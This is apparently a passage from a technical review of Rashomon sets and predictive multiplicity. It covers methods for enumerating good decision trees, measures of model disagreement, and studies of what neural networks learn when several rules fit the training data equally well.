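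To put a number on this, they imagine drawing the simple class at random from the complex one. If a share *r* of the complex class is good, then *m* random draws include at least one good model with a probability of about

$$1-(1-r)^m.$$

With *r* at 1 percent and *m* at 526, this is 99.5 percent. A good model here is one whose error on future data from the same source is within γ of the lowest error in the complex class. Write *L*(*f*\*) for that lowest error and *L̂*(*g*) for the training error of the best simple model. If the simple class contains a good model, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

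$$\hat L(g)\le L(f^*)+\gamma+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2n}},$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and *b* is the largest possible loss. For 1,000 examples, a largest loss of 1 and an ε of 0.005, the last term is about 0.05. The best simple model's training error would then be at most five percentage points, plus γ, above the lowest error that the complex class can achieve. A matching lower bound limits how much of its training accuracy could be luck, and that bound is tighter when there are fewer simple models.

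Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random, and that the condition on future error can't be checked. The random version is also of little use for decision trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, cite a finding that even large Rashomon sets make up only around 10⁻³⁷ percent of the models in the class. At that ratio, a random simple class would need about 5 × 10³⁹ members to be as sure of including a good one. If short trees do well, it must be because they differ from a random sample.

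A second theorem replaces random sampling with the assumptions that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss. Under these assumptions, a larger Rashomon set guarantees more simple, accurate models. But if the best complex model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss, a good simple model exists even if the rest of the Rashomon set is tiny. The size of the set affects how many such models there are. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

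Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. They tried model classes of increasing complexity, such as deeper and deeper trees, on 52 datasets. On every dataset, the lowest training error at first fell while the Rashomon ratio held steady or grew, and then the error largely stopped improving while the ratio shrank. They also found that different learning methods tended to perform about equally well when Rashomon sets were large. A developer can therefore compare several methods as a quick check on whether a search for a simpler model may succeed.

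In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) add an explanation of why the ratios are often large in fields such as lending and criminal justice. Outcomes there are noisy, and complex models fit the noise and do badly on validation data. Analysts therefore move to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models is close to the best. They also introduce pattern diversity, the average difference in predictions between distinct patterns of labels in the Rashomon set, and give reasons why it tends to grow with noise.

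### What existence leaves open

Nobody disputes that simple models exist for data that is ambiguous in the strict sense. The 2018 warning was about the model that ordinary training returns. Both positions can be true of the ten patients. Two one-line rules fit perfectly, but a method that chose at random among the 27 perfect rules would have a 93 percent chance of returning one that uses both tests.

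A good simple model also may not follow the rule that holds elsewhere. The guarantees above cover only future data from the same source, and we can't use that data to tell "A is at least 6" from "B is at least 6", just as we couldn't use a random test set to tell the rules apart on the quadrant data. If the hospital starts to see patients with a high score on A and a low score on B, one of the two rules will be wrong about all of them.

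Rudin and colleagues' strongest point holds despite this objection, because an expert who sees both rules may know which one to reject. So in practice, much depends on whether anyone can list the good models.

### How to list every good tree

Decision trees up to four questions deep, built from 20 yes-or-no features, come in about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ forms, too many to check one by one. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, nevertheless found a way to list all the good ones. They score a tree by

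$$\text{share of training examples it gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves},$$

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the price of each leaf. Lower scores are better. Their program, TreeFARMS, then works as follows:

1. It finds the best tree with an existing solver and multiplies that tree's score by 1 + ε to get a threshold.
2. It builds trees piece by piece. For each unfinished tree, it adds up the mistakes in the finished leaves and the price of all the leaves, and assumes that the unfinished parts will make no mistakes.
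3. If even this optimistic score is above the threshold, it discards the unfinished tree along with every tree that could grow from it.
4. For each group of training examples that remains, it considers making the group a leaf and splitting it on every feature. After a split, it pairs good subtrees on the left with good subtrees on the right and keeps the pairs whose combined score is within the threshold.
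5. It stores subtrees with equal scores together, so that it doesn't have to write out every combination.

The ten-patient example shows why the third step saves so much work. With λ at 0.01, the tree for "A is at least 6" has two leaves and a score of 0.02, so the threshold is 0.022 if ε is 0.1. Suppose an unfinished tree labels as healthy every patient whose A is at least 9. It already mislabels two of the ten patients, so its score will be above 0.2 however it is completed, and the program can drop it at once. A tighter version of the check also counts mistakes that are unavoidable because two examples have identical features but different labels.

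The penalty on leaves also excludes the combinations. Any tree that uses both tests needs at least three leaves, so it scores at least 0.03. With ε at 0.1, TreeFARMS would list only the two pure rules. With ε at 0.5, it would also list the combinations, most of them at least twice, because a tree for "A is at least 6, or B is at least 9" can apply either test first. Published counts of trees are therefore larger than the number of distinct rules.

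With λ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, Xin and colleagues found about 100 million good trees for Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, in 46 seconds. At the same settings, the search took 3 seconds on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting rearrest, and 270 seconds on a survey about coupons for bars. With a smaller penalty per leaf and a tolerance of 15 percent, COMPAS had around 10¹² good trees. A set that large doesn't fit in a computer's memory, so the program draws random samples from it.

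Xin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary methods find the same trees. They trained random forests and two kinds of single tree on many subsets of the data, and sampled trees with BART, a Bayesian method. In the time TreeFARMS took to find 100 million trees for Monk2, BART found 488 different ones and the other methods found about 20,000 each. Most of these trees weren't good enough for the Rashomon set. This confirms that retraining a model many times is a poor way to explore the alternatives. It is weaker evidence that simple models are hard to find, because a solver that searches directly for the best tree can give a user one that is simple and accurate.

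No one can read a list of 100 million trees, so it needs a summary. Xin and colleagues computed one summary, the lowest and highest importance of each feature across all the good trees. In the bar survey, two features that record how often people go to bars ranked highest on both measures, so every good tree depended on them. The ten patients would give a different result. Scrambling the scores on test A raises the error of "A is at least 6" from 0 to about 50 percent but doesn't affect "B is at least 6". The importance of test A therefore ranges from none to total, as does that of test B. Such wide ranges are a sign that features can substitute for each other.

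### Faster and finer lists since 2022

TreeFARMS runs out of memory on many larger datasets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an exact method that a user can stop at any time and still have a usable list. PRAXIS, the 2026 method from Heile and colleagues, gives up exactness for speed. Before it explores a split, it completes both sides with quickly built trees. If the total score is then too high, it drops the split. Otherwise it explores both sides, and whenever it finds a better subtree on one side, it allows more mistakes on the other. Every tree on the list is good, but the list may miss a few good trees because the quick completion made a split look worse than it was.

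The table shows running times from the PRAXIS paper for trees up to five questions deep, with λ at 0.02 and ε at 0.03. A dash means the program needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Dataset | Examples | Yes-or-no features | TreeFARMS | SORTeD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
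| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | – | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | – | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | – | – | 40 minutes |

On the datasets where an exact list of the good trees was available, PRAXIS found more than 98 percent of them on average, and it found all of them on most of these datasets. On four large datasets, the researchers also retrained a fast single-tree method on random resamples of the data for as long as PRAXIS ran. This found none or only a small fraction of the good trees, much as in the 2022 comparison.

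All three programs need yes-or-no features, so someone has to choose cutoffs for numerical ones beforehand. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, August 2026) removed this restriction with the first exact method that uses the order of the numbers. It reports that a coarse choice of cutoffs can hide many good trees and important features. This would happen with the ten patients if an analyst turned test B into the single question "is B at least 8?" The best rule for B would then make two mistakes, so test B would drop out of the Rashomon set at both tolerances and the data would no longer look ambiguous.

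### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Having many good models matters less if they all make the same predictions. Marx and colleagues say a problem has predictive multiplicity when competing models give conflicting predictions. They measure it in two ways, both relative to a baseline model, usually the most accurate one. *Ambiguity* is the share of training examples on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single competing model disagrees with it.

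For the ten patients, take "A is at least 6" as the baseline. At zero tolerance, the only competitor is "B is at least 6", which labels all ten patients the same way, so ambiguity and discrepancy are both zero. At a tolerance of 0.1, there are five competitors:

| Competing rule | Patient who gets a different label |
|---|---|
| "A is at least 5" | 5 |
| "A is at least 7" | 6 |
| "B is at least 5" | 2 |
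| "B is at least 6" | none |
| "B is at least 7" | 8 |

Four of the ten patients appear in the table, so ambiguity is 40 percent. No competing model changes more than one patient's label, so discrepancy is 10 percent.

"Ambiguity" has a narrower meaning here than in "ambiguous dataset". These data are perfectly ambiguous in the broader sense, but their ambiguity score at zero tolerance is zero. Marx and colleagues intend this result. They count it as predictive multiplicity when competing models make different predictions on the training data, but not when the models agree on those predictions and disagree only about which features matter.

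The same point follows from a bound they prove. When two models give an example different labels and only two labels are possible, exactly one of the models is wrong. The number of disagreements therefore can't exceed the two models' mistakes added together. If the baseline has error *e* and a competitor has at most *e* + ε, then

$$\text{discrepancy}\le 2e+\varepsilon.$$

With a perfect baseline and no tolerance, this is zero. The measure can be largest when the best model is poor. In one of the paper's examples, the label is an exclusive-or of two features, which no linear model can represent. Four linear models each get 75 of 100 points right, and any two disagree on 50 points. The predicted label of every point depends on which model someone picks, so the ambiguity is 100 percent even though every label in the data is correct.

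An analyst can apply the same formulas to inputs outside the training set. Over all 100 pairs of test scores, the two perfect rules conflict on 50 percent, and at least two of the six rules at the wider tolerance conflict on 68 percent. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends both measures to models that estimate a risk, by counting the examples whose estimate changes by at least a chosen amount. It also notes that if a system declined to predict wherever competing models conflict, ambiguity would be the share of cases it declined. A system that did this with the two perfect rules could label all ten patients, but it would refer half of all possible score pairs to a doctor.

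On real data, models of similar accuracy often disagree about the training examples. Marx and colleagues fitted linear models to eight datasets about rearrest and missed court dates in the United States. For each person, they searched for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction, and counted the person if the model was within one percentage point of the best. They counted between 4 and 53 percent of people, depending on the dataset. In COMPAS, the best model had an error of 32.7 percent. Ambiguity, the share of people counted this way, was 44 percent, and a single competing model reversed 17 percent of the predictions. In the data on violent rearrest, the choice of model affected predictions for 73 percent of African-Americans and 37 percent of white people.

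Errors this large suggest that many of the conflicts come from outcomes that the features can't predict, rather than from two clean rules that disagree on new inputs. The study still shows, again, that ordinary training finds only a small part of the Rashomon set. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to COMPAS with different penalties, the apparent ambiguity was 10 percent and the discrepancy 7 percent. They recommend that developers report such figures, but warn that a low figure from this kind of check doesn't prove that competing models agree.

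### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for only a few kinds of model, including trees. For neural networks, they usually have to use retrained copies instead, as D'Amour and colleagues did in their work on underspecification. In their clearest case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

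They also compared predictions on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings. Two copies of the network disagreed on 51 percent of these photographs, compared with 25 percent of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object. Part of this increase is expected, because the networks were right about only 26 percent of the ObjectNet photographs, and models that make more mistakes have more opportunities to disagree. But the differences in accuracy between copies were also larger than chance would explain, so some copies had learned something that worked better on these photographs.

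A larger network called BiT, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, reached 86.2 percent accuracy on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On images with altered contrast, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, so greater accuracy had not removed the problem. Both networks are now old, and these figures can't be applied to current models without new measurements.

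Another case from D'Amour and colleagues uses linear models and is closer to a choice between rules. Geneticists predict traits by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always appear together, and geneticists usually keep one from each such cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All performed about equally well on people from the mostly British population used for training. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135. The standard method for choosing variants did no better on the second group than a random choice. As with the lasso's identical features, the training data could not determine which member of a cluster mattered, even though anyone could read the models' coefficients.

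Retraining finds only the models that training tends to reach, which is why D'Amour and colleagues describe their approach as conservative. If every seed leads to the same rule, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the retrained models will give the same results on every stress test, even if many other rules also fit the data.

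## What has been found inside networks trained on ambiguous data

Stress tests show that retrained networks behave differently from one another, but not what each network has learned. Researchers can investigate this by building a training set from competing rules they know exactly. They can then compare a network's answers with each rule's answers on inputs where the rules disagree, or look inside the network for traces of the rules.

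With only two labels, such a comparison can never refute the claim that a network mixes two rules, because a gate that is free to choose either rule for each input can produce any pattern of labels where the rules disagree. A task with many possible answers is a better test because the network can give an answer that neither rule gives.

### Networks trained where two multiplication tables agree

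A group is a set of elements with an operation, often called multiplication, that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5, in which multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

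Two different groups can have multiplication tables that agree in many places. For example, two groups can have the same six elements, each consisting of a position on a clock with the hours 0, 1 and 2 and a switch that is on or off. In both groups, the product's switch is on if exactly one of the two elements has its switch on. In the first group, the product's clock position is always the sum of the two positions. In the second group, it is the sum if the first element's switch is off, and the first position minus the second if that switch is on.

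These two tables agree on 24 of the 36 possible pairs and disagree on the other 12. For example, when both elements of a pair are at position 1 and the first element's switch is on, the first table puts the product at position 1 + 1 = 2 and the second at 1 − 1 = 0. A network could also answer 1, or get the switch wrong, and then no mixture of the two tables would describe it. The 12 disputed pairs can be filled in 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, ways, and only 2¹² = 4,096 of these take each answer from one of the two tables.

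Researchers used larger groups of this kind to see what networks with one hidden layer would learn. They began with S5 and A5 × Z2, which each have 120 elements. The two tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 pairs, or 55 percent, and they trained 100 networks on exactly those pairs, changing only the random starting weights. They then trained 10,000 networks on S4, the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and A4 × Z2. They counted a table as learned if the network also matched it on the pairs outside the training set.

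| Groups | Networks | Learned neither table | Learned the first table | Learned the second table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5 × Z2 | 100 | about 90% | about 4% | about 6% |
| S4 and A4 × Z2 | 10,000 | 93% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

The difference between 4 and 6 networks in the first row could easily be chance. In the second row, training rarely produced either table, but when it did, it favored S4, which appeared 13 times as often as the other table.

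The researchers add that the functions learned by the remaining networks were diverse and, in general, not simply combinations of the two tables. This counts against the idea that networks trained on ambiguous data learn only mixtures of the rules that fit. Ross and colleagues predicted in 2018 that standard training would probably combine those rules, but most of these networks fitted the training data perfectly and did something else on all other inputs. They may also be harder to interpret than mixtures. Someone who knows both rules in a mixture still has to find the gate, but knowing both tables may not help at all in understanding one of these networks.

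The researchers describe most of the networks that learned neither table as having memorized the training pairs, but memorization can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, they trained networks on a random 60 percent of the pairs where the tables agree, and those networks always got the other 40 percent right, which they could not have done by only memorizing the training pairs. The networks had evidently found a regularity that covers the pairs where the tables agree, without extending it to either full table. Some of them later learned one of the tables completely.

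Simplicity bias offers a partial explanation for which table the networks learned. The researchers recorded each network's training loss, the size of its weights and its local learning coefficient, an estimate of complexity based on how freely the weights can vary before the loss rises. Networks that had learned S4 tended to score lower on all three. But the training loss and the learning coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment couldn't separate them. Many networks that had learned neither table also scored low on both, and the researchers suspect that some of these had learned a simple rule that nobody had thought of.

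Other pairs of groups gave different results. For two groups with 96 elements whose multiplication tables agree on 75 percent of pairs of elements, the networks learned only the table in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For two groups with 100 elements and 51 percent agreement, they never learned either table. The researchers could not find a measure of a group's complexity that always predicted which table the networks would learn.

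Networks that had learned one of the two tables stopped changing their answers. Those that had learned neither often kept changing theirs late in training, but only for pairs outside the training set. The researchers also took networks that had learned S5 from a random sample of its whole table and kept training them on only the ambiguous pairs. About 7 percent partly lost S5 while still getting every ambiguous pair right, and a few of those later recovered it. These networks could lose S5 because the training loss no longer depended on their answers to the other pairs.

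### Counting brackets or matching them

A task with two labels can reveal a mixture of rules if the gate is simple. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, with each opening bracket before its closing partner. Both rules accept "()(())" and reject "(()))", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

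The million training strings satisfied either both rules or neither. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier symbols to use), the strength of weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

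The networks fell into clusters. Some followed the counting rule, others mostly followed the nesting rule, and a third group accepted a string exactly when it began with an opening bracket. The third group could not have been using the first symbol alone on ordinary strings, because that would have mislabelled half of the strings that both rules reject.

This third behaviour is an input-dependent mixture with a very simple gate. On the test strings, the network's labels match the counting rule when the first bracket is an opening one and the nesting rule when it is a closing one. The mixture is readable, because a person could also write it as a third simple rule, "the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and the first bracket is an opening one", which labels all the training strings correctly.

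Li and colleagues instead explain it as a remnant of an early stage of training. Many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage before counting. They hypothesize that the network learns to suppress this early circuit on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Weight decay tends to remove unused parts, and its effect supports this hypothesis. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay followed the counting rule, and only one-layer networks trained without it ended up in the third group.

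Which rule deeper networks learned depended partly on the random seed. Weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so the rule that a simplicity penalty favors also depended on the architecture. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also uses a choice between a counting rule and a hierarchical one. It reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule.

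Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's internal activity on ordinary strings could predict which rule it would follow on the test strings. They looked for attention heads that track depth, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. If the depth is ever negative, the string doesn't nest. Among two- and three-layer networks, those with a depth-tracking head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings.

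But a depth-tracking head didn't always cause the behaviour it predicted. The researchers replaced all the attention patterns in each network with uniform ones, so that every head attended equally to every position available to it. This damaged the nesting rule in networks whose heads picked out negative depths. Networks whose heads matched the sign of the final depth instead followed the nesting rule more often, so those heads had been interfering with the rule they predicted.

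The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.5 percent on average, and its effects on ordinary and test strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Someone who tested the networks only on ordinary strings would have concluded that attention patterns barely mattered. The input gradient can miss gates in a similar way. These networks are small and the task is artificial. Li and colleagues expect that random variation may matter less in larger models.

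### Language models that match in training and differ elsewhere

The best-known language example is less exact, because neither rule fits the data perfectly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies differed only in random factors, and their accuracy on ordinary test pairs ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent.

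The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial clues. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs that swap the subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. A copy that treated any two sentences with the same words as equivalent would score 0.

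Even the best copy got a third of the swapped pairs wrong, so none of them applied a word-order rule consistently. A copy that scores 40 percent gives different answers to pairs with the same structure, as an input-dependent mixture of rules might. We can't tell from the score what the gate responds to, or whether a gate is the right description.

A later analysis suggests that the copies fell into two types. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one type as using sentence structure with some success and the other as ignoring word order and failing badly. It also summarizes a finding from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) that sorting the copies by their scores on HANS pairs with overlapping words gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by the basin their weights lie in. A basin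 is a region of weight settings with low loss, separated from other basins by settings with higher loss. This suggests that each copy learned one of two strategies, rather than the 100 copies blending both in different proportions, though there was still variation within the groups.

In grammar tasks, two rules can fit the same training examples equally well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn "The cat does chase the mice that do hide" into "Does the cat chase the mice that do hide?" But the linear rule incorrectly turns "The cat that doesn't purr does sleep" into "Doesn't the cat that purr does sleep?"

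All the training questions were ambiguous, but the networks also practised copying statements, which had a large effect on the rule they learned for questions. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the statements had no clause in the middle, like "that doesn't purr" in the example, but most learned it when all the statements had one. In both cases, every network scored 100 percent on ordinary test questions.

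Some training runs never settled when the training data mixed statement types. Qin and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on unambiguous questions every 2,000 steps and calculated the average size of the change between consecutive measurements. A network that swung between 20 and 80 percent at every measurement would score 0.6, and one that never changed would score 0. Accuracy on ordinary questions was stable throughout, so the usual training curves did not show the swings.

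The stable runs ended at either 100 or 0 percent, applying one rule everywhere. When 10 percent of the statements favored the linear rule and the rest favored the hierarchical one, some stable runs ended with the linear rule and others with the hierarchical rule. The unstable runs ended between 0 and 100 percent, and the less stable a run was, the less consistently the network applied either rule. This resembles the group experiment, in which networks that had learned a full table stopped changing their answers, while many of the others kept changing theirs.

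Qin and colleagues found something like a mixture mainly in networks that had not yet settled on one rule. These networks' final accuracy depended on when training stopped. An explanation of such a network might be correct for one saved copy and wrong for the next, even if both copies behaved the same on ordinary data.

Networks whose practice statements used fewer than five distinct sentence structures were an important exception. Their training was stable, but they committed to neither rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen but not to new ones, although they may not have been using the linear rule on the new ones either. With between 5 and 20 structures, training became unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

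A network that fails to learn a rule from ambiguous data may still be able to represent it. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) compared networks that read sentences word by word with networks built around the sentence's syntax tree. The tree-based networks tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the data fit more than one rule. But when the training questions clearly supported one rule, both kinds of network learned that rule, whichever it was, and chose the first word of the question with 100 percent accuracy. Suitable data could therefore override the tree-based networks' bias toward the hierarchical rule.

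### Arithmetic from many partial heuristics

A network can also combine procedures when none of them could do the task alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The largest was Llama3-70B, but most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

They located the relevant parts with activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measures how the answer changes. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the model's performance on each type of sum.

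The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the prompt. Many neurons responded to a recognizable pattern, such as a subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of matching answers. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that the heuristic should cover.

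Weak clues can add up to a correct answer. As an invented example, suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results from 155 to 165. The first two both favor 158, 168 and 178, but only 158 fits all three. No step resembles the borrowing and carrying taught in school.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the heuristics caused the answers by switching off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the prompts that heuristic covers, and by less on other prompts. Most answers survived because other heuristics still supported them. When the researchers switched off neurons from several heuristics relevant to a given prompt, accuracy dropped much further than when they switched off the same number of other neurons. In another model,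 Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

Each heuristic's contribution varies with the input, since its neurons are active only for some pairs of numbers. But a heuristic such as "the result is between 150 and 180" can't answer a question alone and doesn't apply to most sums, so this is not a mixture of rules that each fit the training data. Arithmetic is also not strictly an ambiguous task here, because the model gets some sums wrong. The mistakes didn't come from too few relevant heuristics, since wrong answers involved slightly more of them on average, but those heuristics gave the correct answer less support in total.

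The experiment shows how a network can be hard to summarize even when its parts are easy to describe. Each neuron has a pattern that a person can see in a plot, but a full account would have to list thousands of these patterns and their strengths. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognize, so a more compact description in other terms might exist. They also studied models that process a number such as 226 as one unit, and a model that processes digits separately could work differently.

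### Four algorithms with one set of weights

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) directly measured the weights of a mixture in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from its input without further training. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the present one. Each network saw sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, usually with ten states each.

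A network can predict the next state by *retrieval*, which means working out which memorized chain the sequence resembles, or by *inference*, which means estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either can use the frequencies of single states or of pairs of successive states, which gives four algorithms.

Retrieval and inference can agree on familiar chains and differ sharply on new ones. Suppose a network was trained on two weather patterns, one where the weather stays the same on 90 percent of days and one where it stays the same on 10 percent. The network is then given a record of 100 days from a new place, where the weather stayed the same on 60 of them. Inference from pairs of consecutive days puts the chance of no change tomorrow at about 60 percent. Retrieval selects the first memorized pattern, which is about 10¹⁹ times as likely as the second to produce this record,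 and gives 90 percent. If the weather had stayed the same on 90 of the 100 days, both methods would have given about 90 percent.

Park and colleagues searched for the weights that bring a combination of the four algorithms closest to the network's own predictions, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(p_{\text{network}}(\mathbf{x})-\sum_{a} w_a\,p_a(\mathbf{x})\right)^2\right],$$

where *a* runs over the algorithms, the weights *w*ₐ can't be negative, and they add up to 1. Unlike the weights in an input-dependent mixture, *w*ₐ doesn't depend on the input **x**. The researchers fitted one set of weights to sequences from 300 chains, and repeated this at different points in training.

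Park and colleagues found that a fixed-weight mixture of known procedures fit the network almost perfectly in every setting they tried, so adding a gate would explain little more on those sequences. This is the clearest evidence of such a mixture in a trained network. However, they also found that changing how much of a sequence the network sees can change which algorithm dominates, so input length may work as a gate.

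When trained on 64 chains, the network first relied on inference from single states and then switched to inference from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it began to move slowly towards retrieval from pairs, which is slightly more accurate on the training chains, and its performance on new chains then got worse. Developers usually watch the training loss, which changed smoothly and so would not have revealed the switch.

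A good fit can be misleading when the algorithms give nearly the same predictions, because many different weights would fit about equally well. To check for this, Park and colleagues took weights fitted only to familiar chains and used them to predict the network's performance on new chains, where the algorithms' predictions differ much more. The predicted performance rose and fell with the actual performance, which would be unlikely if the weights were arbitrary.

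The training data here slightly favored retrieval over inference, and this small advantage eventually decided the outcome. The fitted weights and the arithmetic heuristics are therefore not direct evidence of what happens when several complete rules fit equally well. But they do show that one network can run several procedures at once, in proportions that may stay the same across inputs or change with every prompt.

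### Several explanations of one network

The explanations produced by mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, can also be ambiguous. A circuit explanation identifies part of a network as responsible for its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that one network can have several such explanations. This can happen even when the training data are unambiguous and the network's behaviour is fully known.

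*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes how two earlier teams reached different conclusions about the same kind of network, one trained on group multiplication. One team argued that the network represents the elements as matrices and multiplies them. The other argued that each neuron rules out some of the wrong answers, and that together the neurons leave only the right one. The networks learned from a single multiplication table, so the teams disagreed about how the networks computed the answers, not about which rule they followed.

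Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. Their own explanation combines the two accounts. To compare the explanations, they turned each into a method for proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks they trained, in 30 percent of the time it takes to test every pair. The earlier explanations gave no useful bound.

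Ambiguous data and competing explanations make each other worse. When the data are ambiguous, an explanation of one network may not apply to another with the same training accuracy. Each network may also have several explanations that fit the measurements. If researchers measure only on ordinary inputs, two explanations can pass every test and still imply different answers in the disagreement region.

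On the quadrant data, for instance, one explanation might say that a network adds *x* and *y*, and another that it checks whether both are positive. Both explanations predict the same label for every training point, but at (−3, 5) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. A researcher who accepted the wrong explanation would be confidently wrong about that point, even if the explanation had matched the network's behaviour on a million ordinary examples.

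Activation patching can sometimes separate such explanations without new data. Suppose one part of the network represents *x* and another represents *y*. A researcher can run the network on (5, 5) and replace the activity of the *x* part with its activity on (−3, −3). This puts the network in the state it would be in at (−3, 5), even though the rules agree on both inputs the researcher used. The method works only if the network represents *x* and *y* separately. If it stores them together as *x* + *y*, patching replaces both at once, and the researcher needs a real input on which the rules disagree.

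## Training several models so that each learns a different rule

Besides examining a trained network with activation patching, a developer can train several networks and penalize them for resembling one another, hoping that each will learn a different rule. Retraining from new random starts is unlikely to produce different rules by itself, since the networks that Ross retrained on the quadrant data tended to learn the diagonal again.

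### Penalizing the features an earlier model used

In 2017, Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called find-another-explanation, which trains one network after another:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Compute its input gradient at every training example, and mark each feature whose entry is at least a set fraction (often 0.67) of the largest entry.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on large gradient entries at the marked places.
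4. Add the new network's most influential features to the marks and repeat. Stop when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

On the five-by-five-pixel images, the first network used the corners and the second used the three top pixels, so the method found both rules. The third did no better than guessing, though Ross warns that this result may be misleading because the penalty was by then so strong. On the records that combined tumours with flowers, later networks relied less on the flower measurements. They also became more accurate on test records without those measurements, although the program had no information that the measurements would be missing.

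The method fails on the quadrant data. The first network learns a diagonal rule such as "*x* + *y* is positive", which depends equally on *x* and *y*, so the program marks both features at every training point. The second network is then penalized for using either one. For example, a linear classifier with weights *a* and *b* gives the point (1, 1) a score of *a* + *b*. For a given score, the penalty is proportional to *a*² + *b*², which is lowest when the weights are equal. The penalty therefore pushes the second model back towards the mixture, just as ridge regression splits a coefficient evenly between identical features.

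Marking features also can't separate rules that use the same features. "*xy* is positive" and "*x*² − *y*² is positive" both depend on *x* and *y*, so penalizing the features one rule uses also penalizes the other.

### Comparing how two models respond to small changes

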